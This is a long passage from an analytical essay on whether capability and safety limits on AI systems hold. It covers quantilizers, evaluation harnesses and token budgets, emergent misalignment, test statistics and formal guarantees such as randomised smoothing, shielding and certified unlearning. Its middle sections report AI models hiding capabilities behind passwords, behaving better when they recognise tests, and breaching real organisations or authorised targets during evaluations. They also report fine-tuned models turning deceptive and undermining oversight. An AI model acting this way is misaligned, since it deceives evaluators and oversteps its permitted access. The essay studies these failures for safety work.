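A quantilizer's safety depends on its base. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trusted base would come from. The usual suggestion is human behaviour, since people rarely cause catastrophes by accident. A developer could train a model to imitate people and use its outputs as the base. But to be 95% confident that the model causes a particular harm less than one time in a million, the developer would need about three million trials in which the harm never occurred. Each trial would also have to resemble real use closely enough for the harm to be possible.

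The base must also contain useful plans. If people would think of a certain solution only one time in a million, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to choose it reliably. The bound then allows a one-in-a-million disaster to become certain. A quantilizer can therefore improve on ordinary human work, but it can't safely search for solutions as rare as the disasters its designers fear. A similar worry, discussed on Arbital, is that if good long-run outcomes are very unlikely from where we are now, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of them.

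### Parts of the system that are not mild

A system with a limited goal may contain a part whose goal is unlimited. Arbital gives the example of a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible. The system may also start an outside process that isn't mild. MIRI replies that for a satisficer, building a maximiser is as acceptable as any other successful plan, but this isn't true for a quantilizer. If delegating to a maximiser is rare in the base distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it either.

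That reply is weaker now than it was in 2015, because programmers routinely hand work to AI agents. A base copied from their behaviour would include starting an agent as an ordinary step. The designer would have to remove such steps from the base or require every agent the system starts to be equally mild.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA system has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but they note that this only removes the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. A model might have picked up long-term aims elsewhere, for example from its pretraining or from the character its developers tried to give it. Turner now goes further in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a web page about his 2020 paper, and calls it a misconception that reward "incentivizes" behaviour at all. In his view, reward shapes a network's circuits during training, and the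 network need not pursue reward afterwards. If he is right, a mild training objective doesn't guarantee a mild system, and developers would have to examine what the trained network does.

### The cost in usefulness

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects general limits on the amount of optimisation as a poor trade-off, because they restrict planning and execution everywhere, including in the many cases where hard optimisation would have been harmless. It is more favourable to short planning horizons, citing MONA, because they leave short-term performance intact.

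MONA can also make it harder for a system to learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance, so a system trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In Go this would only be a disadvantage, because the rules define winning exactly. In a task with a flawed reward, a baffling move might be brilliant or might exploit the flaw, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. The researchers intend MONA for later systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, because they think better monitoring is enough.

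## Whether a limit holds when conditions change

A limited goal, a weakened module and a filtered corpus have one thing in common: whoever tests them does so with particular prompts, tools and budgets. To call the resulting limit predictable is to claim that it also holds under conditions nobody has tried. Written out, a bound has this form:

for every condition c in the range C: hazard(c) ≤ L

L is the stated level, such as one working exploit per thousand attempts. A condition includes the wording of the request, the harness, the amount of computation, the environment, any further training and the version of the model. A test measures the hazard under a few of the conditions in C, but the claim applies to all of them.

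A developer can make the claim easier to support by narrowing C, the set of conditions it covers, but people may then use the model outside those conditions. "No working exploits when a user asks through our app" may be true but offer little protection if the same model is also sold through an API. Users choose the wording and often the harness and the budget. The developer controls further training unless the weights are public or stolen.

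### Wording

If each word in a 20-word request has one synonym, there are about a million ways to phrase the request (2²⁰), not counting other languages or cover stories. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these variations.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared elicitation techniques on a deliberately extreme case, language models trained to hide capabilities until given a password. A tester without the password could conclude that such a model lacked the capability. Commercial models presumably have no such password, but Hofstätter and colleagues point out that people have brought out unsuspected abilities in many models, sometimes long after release. A limit can therefore fail without any change to the model, because someone has found a better way to prompt it.

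### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals a player has to work out without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and reported both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

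| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. Someone who had tested only the Standard harness, even at different levels of reasoning effort, would have put the model's ceiling at about 63%.

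OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

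Which figure should a capability limit refer to? For comparing models, ARC Prize makes a good case for the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same interface. Mixing scores from different harnesses misleads people. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated, including in TNW's own coverage, next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

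A limit should be judged by the higher score, because capability means what a system can do when it is well equipped. Retained reasoning and compaction are ordinary settings in OpenAI's programming interface. Suppose the games had measured a hazardous skill and OpenAI had promised a score below 70%. Results from the Standard harness would have supported that promise, but any customer could have exceeded the limit by switching on those two settings.

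Even the higher figure is only the best result so far. Astra had almost no room left to improve on this benchmark, but in a case where the best harness so far yields 40%, another might yield 60%. A developer can reasonably state a limit for only one harness if customers can't replace it, which may be the case for a finished product such as Anthropic's code scanner. That limit no longer holds if the weights leave the company's servers.

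### The token budget

An attacker can also let a model work for longer. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt on simulated networks. It completed all 32 steps of the attack on "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It was still improving when it ran out of tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget, so the test probably didn't show the most it could do.

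*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that performance rises with the logarithm of the computation used, with no sign of a plateau. AISI also reports that, on its separate cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

A hypothetical model that succeeds 20% of the time with 10 million tokens and gains 5 percentage points per doubling would succeed about 37% of the time with 100 million tokens and about 53% with a billion. If a developer tested it at 10 million tokens and announced a limit of 25%, anyone using three times as many tokens would exceed that limit. Developers therefore have to specify a token budget when they state a limit for this kind of task. High reliability would still be expensive, since reaching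 90% would take 14 doublings, or about 164 billion tokens per attempt, and the cost may deter some attackers.

Budget matters less for some other tasks. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, every model levelled off within the standard budget on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks. AISI found that more computation helps most when agents can check their own work, for instance by running code. Retries let the weakened model recover in the ten-step attack under the same condition. A limit on help with slow laboratory work may therefore be less sensitive to the budget than a limit on exploits.

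### The environment

AISI's simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones, partly because a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

An artificial environment can also make a model look weaker than it is. Mythos Preview failed AISI's industrial simulation, "Cooling Tower", in April 2026. It got stuck in the part that simulates an ordinary office network, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

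Testers also cannot always be sure where the test environment ends. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation.

### How little training brings an ability out

Anyone with a model's weights can train it further, and so can many paying customers. How much training they need to undo the limit depends on whether the hazardous ability is suppressed or absent.

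Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, measured how few of a model's parameters need to be trained to bring out an ability it already has. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between pretrained and fully fine-tuned models, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. Language models have millions or billions of parameters, so these are small fractions of the total.

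*Bits That Count* (2026) measures the information a model takes in during fine-tuning. Eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example is enough. The experiments used ordinary tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, so they don't show how little training a weapons-related ability would need. The same measurement could make relearning tests more precise by showing how much information a limited model takes in before it recovers the hazardous ability.

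### Emergent misalignment

Further training can also change behaviour that the training data doesn't cover. Betley and colleagues found the best-known example in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. When they then asked the model about things unrelated to programming, some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a quick way to get cash or argued for eradicating humanity. A model trained on secure code gave no such answers. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

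The rate depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Emergent misalignment threatens limits that depend on how a model behaves, such as refusals and mild goals. A customer could loosen these limits by accident while training a model for an ordinary commercial purpose. Emergent misalignment doesn't give a model new knowledge, so a model that never learned virology won't learn it from training on insecure code.

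Training on data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with either correct or incorrect advice. Training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model.

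More realistic training was less likely to cause broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for cheating on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the resulting model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

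Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common the effect is. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model scored the results. GPT-4o became misaligned, as before. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, which used different random seeds. Three others became misaligned in only one run, so testing a single run could have missed the effect.

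Both of the consistently affected open models have more than 200 billion parameters, so a developer who tried a training recipe on a small model could easily find no misalignment and then see it in the large one. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models every five steps during fine-tuning and found that the misaligned ones had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

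Inspecting the training data may not be enough to prevent such changes. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated only sequences of numbers. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make that model misaligned.

### Rival explanations, and where to test

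Wang and colleagues think fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model learned in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in GPT-4o's activations that responds to toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea that the persona predates the fine-tuning, since it identifies the relevant part of the model's internal space before any misaligned version exists.

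Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They averaged the original model's activations on the training prompts and measured how far its activations on 822 other prompts were from that average. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts harmfulness for a single prompt, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and showed results for the layer with the strongest correlation. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also find that activations from before fine-tuning help predict alignment scores after it.

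The disagreement affects how a developer should test. If a persona takes over the whole model, a few general questions should reveal it. If Li and colleagues are right, a model can pass on prompts far from its training data and fail on prompts close to it, so a general test could miss the problem. They also found that rewriting the training data from advice into code, or code into advice, cut misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. When they took a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse. A monitor built around one case might therefore fail on another, although Wang and colleagues' feature worked across all the misaligned models they examined.

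*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the whole phenomenon. It reports inducing misalignment, but the effect was very sensitive to superficial properties of the data. A small number of good examples at first seemed to realign the models almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. Once the lengths were evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Wang and colleagues' finding that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the effect of insecure code therefore looks less certain, at least until someone repeats it with the same control.

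Some treatments for misalignment may only hide it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained the right contextual trigger. The paper's benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, with 3,202 test items, and excludes items from the field in which the model was fine-tuned. Tests across 8 models and 13 datasets found models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment but quite different problems. A developer who watches only the overall rate could miss, for example, a rise in deception offset by a fall in toxic language.

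### What ten thousand clean tests establish

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000

This is the 95% upper limit. At any higher failure rate, a clean run would have happened less than one time in twenty. For n clean tests, the limit is roughly 3/n.

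A limit of three failures in 10,000 uses allows 300 failures in a million uses, and a popular model can reach a million uses quickly. An attacker who can try 10,000 times against a model that fails at that rate has a 95% chance of at least one success.

The tests also have to be independent. If the developer wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each of them 100 times, the outcomes within a scenario are probably correlated. In the worst case, the 10,000 tests count as only 100, and the limit is 3%.

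A larger difficulty is that the calculation assumes real use resembles the tests. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the tests left out, and the model fails on 5% of those, it could pass every test and still fail 500 times in a million uses, which is above the supposed limit. Attackers make this worse because they look for requests on which the model fails and then repeat them, so the average failure rate over ordinary requests doesn't show how often the model will fail for them.

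The inference is weaker still if the model recognises tests. If it behaves well whenever it recognises one, and it recognises nine in ten, only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean results are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the limit rises to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the results don't establish any limit. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, since it may recognise one without mentioning it. This makes it hard to interpret Claude Mythos 5.2's better behaviour in Anthropic's sandbox, where it voiced more suspicion of being tested.

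After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. The improvement is too large to be chance unless the test was very small. Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3% if the test had 100 independent cases, or about 0.3% if it had 1,000. OpenAI also designed the test around a known incident, and the next one may look different.

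### Margins and repeated tests

A developer who can't test everything can leave a margin by acting when measured ability is still well below the dangerous level. The margin has to cover whatever the tests missed, and results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this can be a lot. Changing two settings nearly tripled Sol's score, and changing the harness multiplied Astra's score at low effort by more than five. A developer who had tested with a poor harness and allowed for the score to double would have left too small a margin. Better elicitation reduces the margin a developer needs, and it probably costs less than holding back a useful model.

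A margin also has to last until the next test. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. Suppose a developer stops at a quarter of the dangerous length, which leaves two doublings. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length doubled every eight months, so the margin would have lasted 16 months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which cuts the margin to just over nine months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend predicted.

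Testing after deliberate fine-tuning has the best record of these precautions. It showed that most unlearning methods only suppress a capability, and that filtered models take more training to restore. The result depends on the tester's skill as an attacker. Glarou and Jaggi therefore searched for the learning rate and schedule that restored each model's medical loss with the fewest tokens. With a single fixed setting, a model might look resistant only because the setting didn't suit it. After such a search, the developer can state a bound such as "below this level after two million tokens of fine-tuning", though it doesn't cover attackers with more text or a better method.

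Fine-tuning a model towards correct answers may also reveal an ability it is holding back, even if it recognises that it is being tested. This helps measure what the model can do, but not what it would choose to do, because the training changes its choices too.

Retesting after each change works if the test can detect the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein's checks every five steps caught misalignment early enough to stop, but a test of the eight original questions might have missed it in some models. The first version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's "Cooling Tower" test, but a newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If AISI had stated a bound for "Mythos Preview" in April, it would have stopped being valid when the model was updated under the same name.

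Developers know when they change a model, but they may not know when someone else publishes a better harness or a new way to prompt it. They should therefore also retest unchanged models from time to time. If a model's weights are public, though, the developer can't withdraw it when a retest shows that the limit no longer holds.

### Forecasting the next model

A forecast would let a developer act before the dangerous model exists. The simplest way to make one is to extrapolate a trend, as AISI did, though AISI warns that its model is neither a prediction nor a law. Over six months, ability grew faster than either of AISI's estimates, and underestimating is the error that matters here. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget in its network simulations, so its measurements probably understated what the models could do. A forecast based on the skills the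 developer meant to teach would have missed the cyber ability of Claude Opus 5, which gained it without training on cyber tasks.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried the narrower task of predicting from a fine-tuning dataset whether it would make a model misbehave in a particular way. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception. They held out the five strongest models and some of the datasets for the final test, so the forecaster had to predict how strong models would behave from results on weaker ones.

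The forecasts were scored by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster ranks a random case in which the failure emerged above a random case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they simply read a sample of the data and gave a probability. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour did worse than guessing.

The researchers' own method scored 0.80. One language model reads the dataset and reports any corrupting patterns, and another rates how coherently those patterns push towards each kind of failure. For each kind of failure, a simple statistical model then combines its rating, the highest rating for any failure, how often it emerged in other training runs, and how often the target model showed it before fine-tuning.

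On a test set in which half the cases were failures, the method was right 69.7% of the time, which is well above chance but not enough for a developer to rely on alone. Its average squared error was 0.134, not much better than the score of about 0.17 a forecaster would have got by always giving a 22% chance of failure, roughly the share of failures in the original test cases. When the researchers used the method's signals to remove suspicious examples from a real training corpus, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions but showed little clear benefit in open-ended conversations. The forecasts also concern how a model tends to behave after fine-tuning, while a developer worried about a hazardous capability needs to know what the next model will be able to do.

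## What can be proved about a limit

A test checks a few of the conditions that a bound covers. A proof can cover all of them, but only under assumptions. Written out, a guarantee has this form:

if assumptions A hold, then for every condition c in the range C, system S has property P

The quantilizer's bound on expected harm is one example of such a guarantee, and it mainly assumes that the system samples from the stated base distribution. Even a correctly proved guarantee can fail to protect anyone. People may use a system that differs from S, P may leave out the harm they care about, C may exclude the changes that occur, or an assumption in A may be false.

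### Randomised smoothing

Someone can often make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove a guarantee against such changes. Their method makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the most common answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂, the result is the same for every image within a distance R:

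R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5 and those two probabilities, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. A distance of 1.0 would let an attacker change 100 pixels by 25 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

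The guarantee works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so how often the classifier gives each answer can't differ much between the two sets. If there are only two classes, moving the image by a distance d leaves the top answer with a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ). In the example, that is at least 63% after a move of 1.0, which is still a majority, and at least 50% after a move of 1.16. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside, so it applies to networks of any size.

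The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, so the statistical limits of testing apply here too. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the 95% lower confidence limit on p₁ is about 0.9997, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.72. Getting the same answer on a million copies would raise the radius only to 2.26. But the theorem extends the result from those samples to every image within the radius, which ordinary testing can't do.

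Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and provably still labels correctly after any change to the image within the radius.

| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Best noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
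| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A larger radius requires more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. The certificate for a single image guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the radius, not that it is correct. If a smoothed safeguard classifier mistook a dangerous request for a harmless one, the certificate would guarantee the same mistake for every nearby request.

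A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, so a developer could add noise to those numbers and calculate a radius within which a guarantee holds. But people who try to get past a safeguard change words, switch languages or add a cover story. Replacing one word may move the input outside the radius, and inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a long request. Cohen and colleagues suspect that other kinds of noise could give guarantees against other kinds of change. For example, swapping in random synonyms might cover the million phrasings of the 20-word request discussed earlier, but an attacker could still get outside that set by splitting the request in two.

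Small differences grow in long tasks. If two runs of an agent differ by one command, the agent gets a different file back, and after a few more steps the runs may have nothing in common. There is also no obvious numerical distance between a harness that discards a model's reasoning and one that keeps it.

### Shielding

Shielding gives guarantees about whole sequences of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a monitor, called a shield, that stops a learning system from taking any action that would break a rule. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the arm never moves while the door is open", and supply a simplified model of the environment. A program then finds the states from which the system can keep to the rule whatever the environment does next. At run time, the shield overrides any action that would take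 the system out of those states.

Suppose a warehouse vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The shield lets it continue towards a wall only if it will still have at least 10 metres left at the next check. The vehicle's controller can be a huge neural network that nobody understands, because the shield checks only the actions the controller proposes. In the 2017 paper's experiments, shielded systems performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better.

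If the floor is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. The proof is still correct, but one of its assumptions is false. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier shields usually assume the dynamics are known, though engineers seldom know them. Its shield uses a range of possible probabilities for what happens after each action and guarantees safety, to a stated probability, for the worst case in that range. The paper proves that the shield allows every policy that is safe in this sense and no others.

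In the example, an engineer who knew only that the braking rate was between 3 and 5 would have the vehicle brake 16.7 metres from the wall. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can also estimate the range from samples, with a stated level of confidence. That level presumably holds only while the floor stays like the one the engineers sampled.

Like a safeguard classifier, a shield blocks a capability without weakening it, but a shield also comes with a proof. The shield needs a definition of unsafe actions based on things it can observe. For a coding agent, "never write outside this folder" meets this requirement, but "never help anyone build a weapon" does not, because whether a paragraph of chemistry helps depends on who reads it and what they already have.

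### Certified unlearning

Most unlearning methods come with test results but no proof. Certified unlearning compares the altered model with one retrained from scratch without the unwanted documents. Training involves chance, so each procedure could produce many different models. The certificate requires that for every set T of possible models:

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

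The same must hold with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the two procedures apart by their results.

This guarantee still holds after fine-tuning. If an attacker fine-tunes both models in the same way, the resulting models satisfy the same inequality, so the unlearned model can't be much easier to restore than one that never saw the documents. Testing a hundred attacks can't establish this, because someone may find a better attack.

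But the certificate doesn't show that the retrained model lacks the capability. Let T be all models that can write a working exploit, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001. If retraining without the documents would produce such a model 1% of the time, unlearning produces one at most 1.2% of the time. If retraining would produce one 95% of the time, because ordinary code teaches most of the skill, then the inequality with the models swapped gives:

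P(unlearned model can write exploits) ≥ (0.95 − 0.001) ÷ e^0.1 ≈ 0.86

In that case the certificate proves that the capability is probably still there. The guarantee is about documents, so unlearning is at best as good as filtering out the same documents. It shares the weaknesses of filtering, which include missing documents that nobody identified and not stopping someone from supplying the knowledge at run time. The strongest proofs are also for simple models whose loss has a single minimum, unlike the loss of a large language model.

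### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

Some writers argue that nobody could ever prove a powerful AI system safe. One version rests on a result about programs in general. No program can always tell whether another program will ever delete your files. If one could, it could also tell whether any program X that leaves files alone ever finishes, because adding a last line to X that deletes your files creates a program that deletes them exactly when X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work that out for every X. Rice's theorem extends this to all properties of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs have or all lack.

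Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They assume that a superintelligence would include every program that a universal computer can run, on input that might be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating such a program, which they call infeasible in theory and in practice.

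The conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The system may run any program at all.
2. The checker must give an answer for every program.
3. The answer must always be correct.

Engineers who verify software give up the second premise. Their checkers accept a program only if it comes with a valid proof, so people can't use many harmless programs, just as a strict safeguard classifier blocks harmless requests. The engineers also give up the first premise by writing programs that are easy to check. For example, a loop that runs exactly ten times obviously finishes, even though Turing proved that no checker can decide this for every loop.

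A language model with fixed weights and a limit on its output always stops, so in principle someone could check it exhaustively. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of 20 tokens, which is too many to check. A proof therefore has to rely on some structure in the model that removes the need to try every case, and large neural networks weren't built to have such structure.

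### When a behaviour is rare but still present

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its framework, that if a language model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring that behaviour out, with a probability that rises with the prompt's length. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it is therefore not safe against people who choose their prompts to defeat the training.

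The framework treats the model's text as a mixture of components, as if several writers had produced it. At least one component, with a weight α above zero, tends to show the unwanted behaviour. The theorem also assumes that this component's text stays statistically distinguishable from the rest by at least β per sentence, and that the prompt can be as long as necessary. The required prompt length then grows roughly in proportion to log(1/α) ÷ β.

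If β is 0.5, this comes to about 28 sentences when α is one in a million and about 41 when α is one in a billion. So training that made the component a thousand times rarer would add only about 14 sentences to the length an attacker needs. These figures omit constants and are only illustrative, but they show why a low rate of bad answers in ordinary use can be poor protection.

Almost every language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so the assumption of a nonzero chance rules out very little. The assumption of a distinct component matters more. A model whose developers filtered virology out of its training data might still answer a virology question correctly by luck, but it has no component that does so reliably, so there is nothing for a prompt to give more weight to. The theorem is therefore a much greater concern for suppressed capabilities than for absent ones. It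 covers only the model itself. A company can cap prompt length or run a separate classifier on prompts, and the theorem doesn't show that an attacker could get past both. It also doesn't show that a given attacker would find the right prompt, or that real models satisfy the assumptions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general programme with three components for proving AI systems safe. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

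People can let an AI that nobody understands find both a plan and a proof that the plan is safe, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the checker can be a few hundred lines of code written by people. Users need to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but not the AI. If no proof is available, the AI doesn't act.

A system must also be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. Yudkowsky's idea of a properly limited task includes a similar requirement. Writing such a specification is routine for keeping a drone inside a safe region, but for "never give harmful advice" it would require a definition of harm and a detailed model of what people do with advice.

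The authors grade components by how much safety each would provide. World models range from learned black-box simulators up to models derived from the laws of physics, and verifiers range from ad hoc tests up to proofs short enough for a person to read. They count only the upper part of each scale as a guarantee, so a proof relative to an opaque learned simulator wouldn't qualify. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, adds that a learned model's accurate predictions don't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

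### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of the programme object that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could show that the design was free of certain internal errors, but they had no proof that the rover would land. Bridges don't come with a proof that they will stand either. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges in support of theory, since about 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better engineering later cut that rate to below 0.4%, but it did so through better estimates and wider safety margins rather than proofs.

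Biology is the critics' strongest case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a worked example of a system that would verify, for any genetic sequence, that its risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a deliberately minimal set of genes. Predicting what a new virus would do to a human body is far harder, and even a perfect theory would need measurements of that body that nobody can make.

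The proponents have three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The guarantee properly weakens as the model gets less reliable, but keeping the probability of a hazard below one in a million would require an extremely accurate model.

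Nobody can predict people's behaviour, but the world model can list everything they might do, and the plan must then be safe in every case. This works well for a vehicle near pedestrians, who can't run at 100 kilometres an hour, but badly for a chatbot, because if readers might do anything with an answer, no useful answer is provably safe.

The second argument is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must have an accurate model of the world, so people should be able to build one too. But the verifier seems to need much more than the AI does, because an attacker only has to predict how one plan will go, while the verifier has to rule out every way a plan could cause harm. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in weights that nobody can interpret, and turning it into a model that experts can audit is a separate, unsolved problem.

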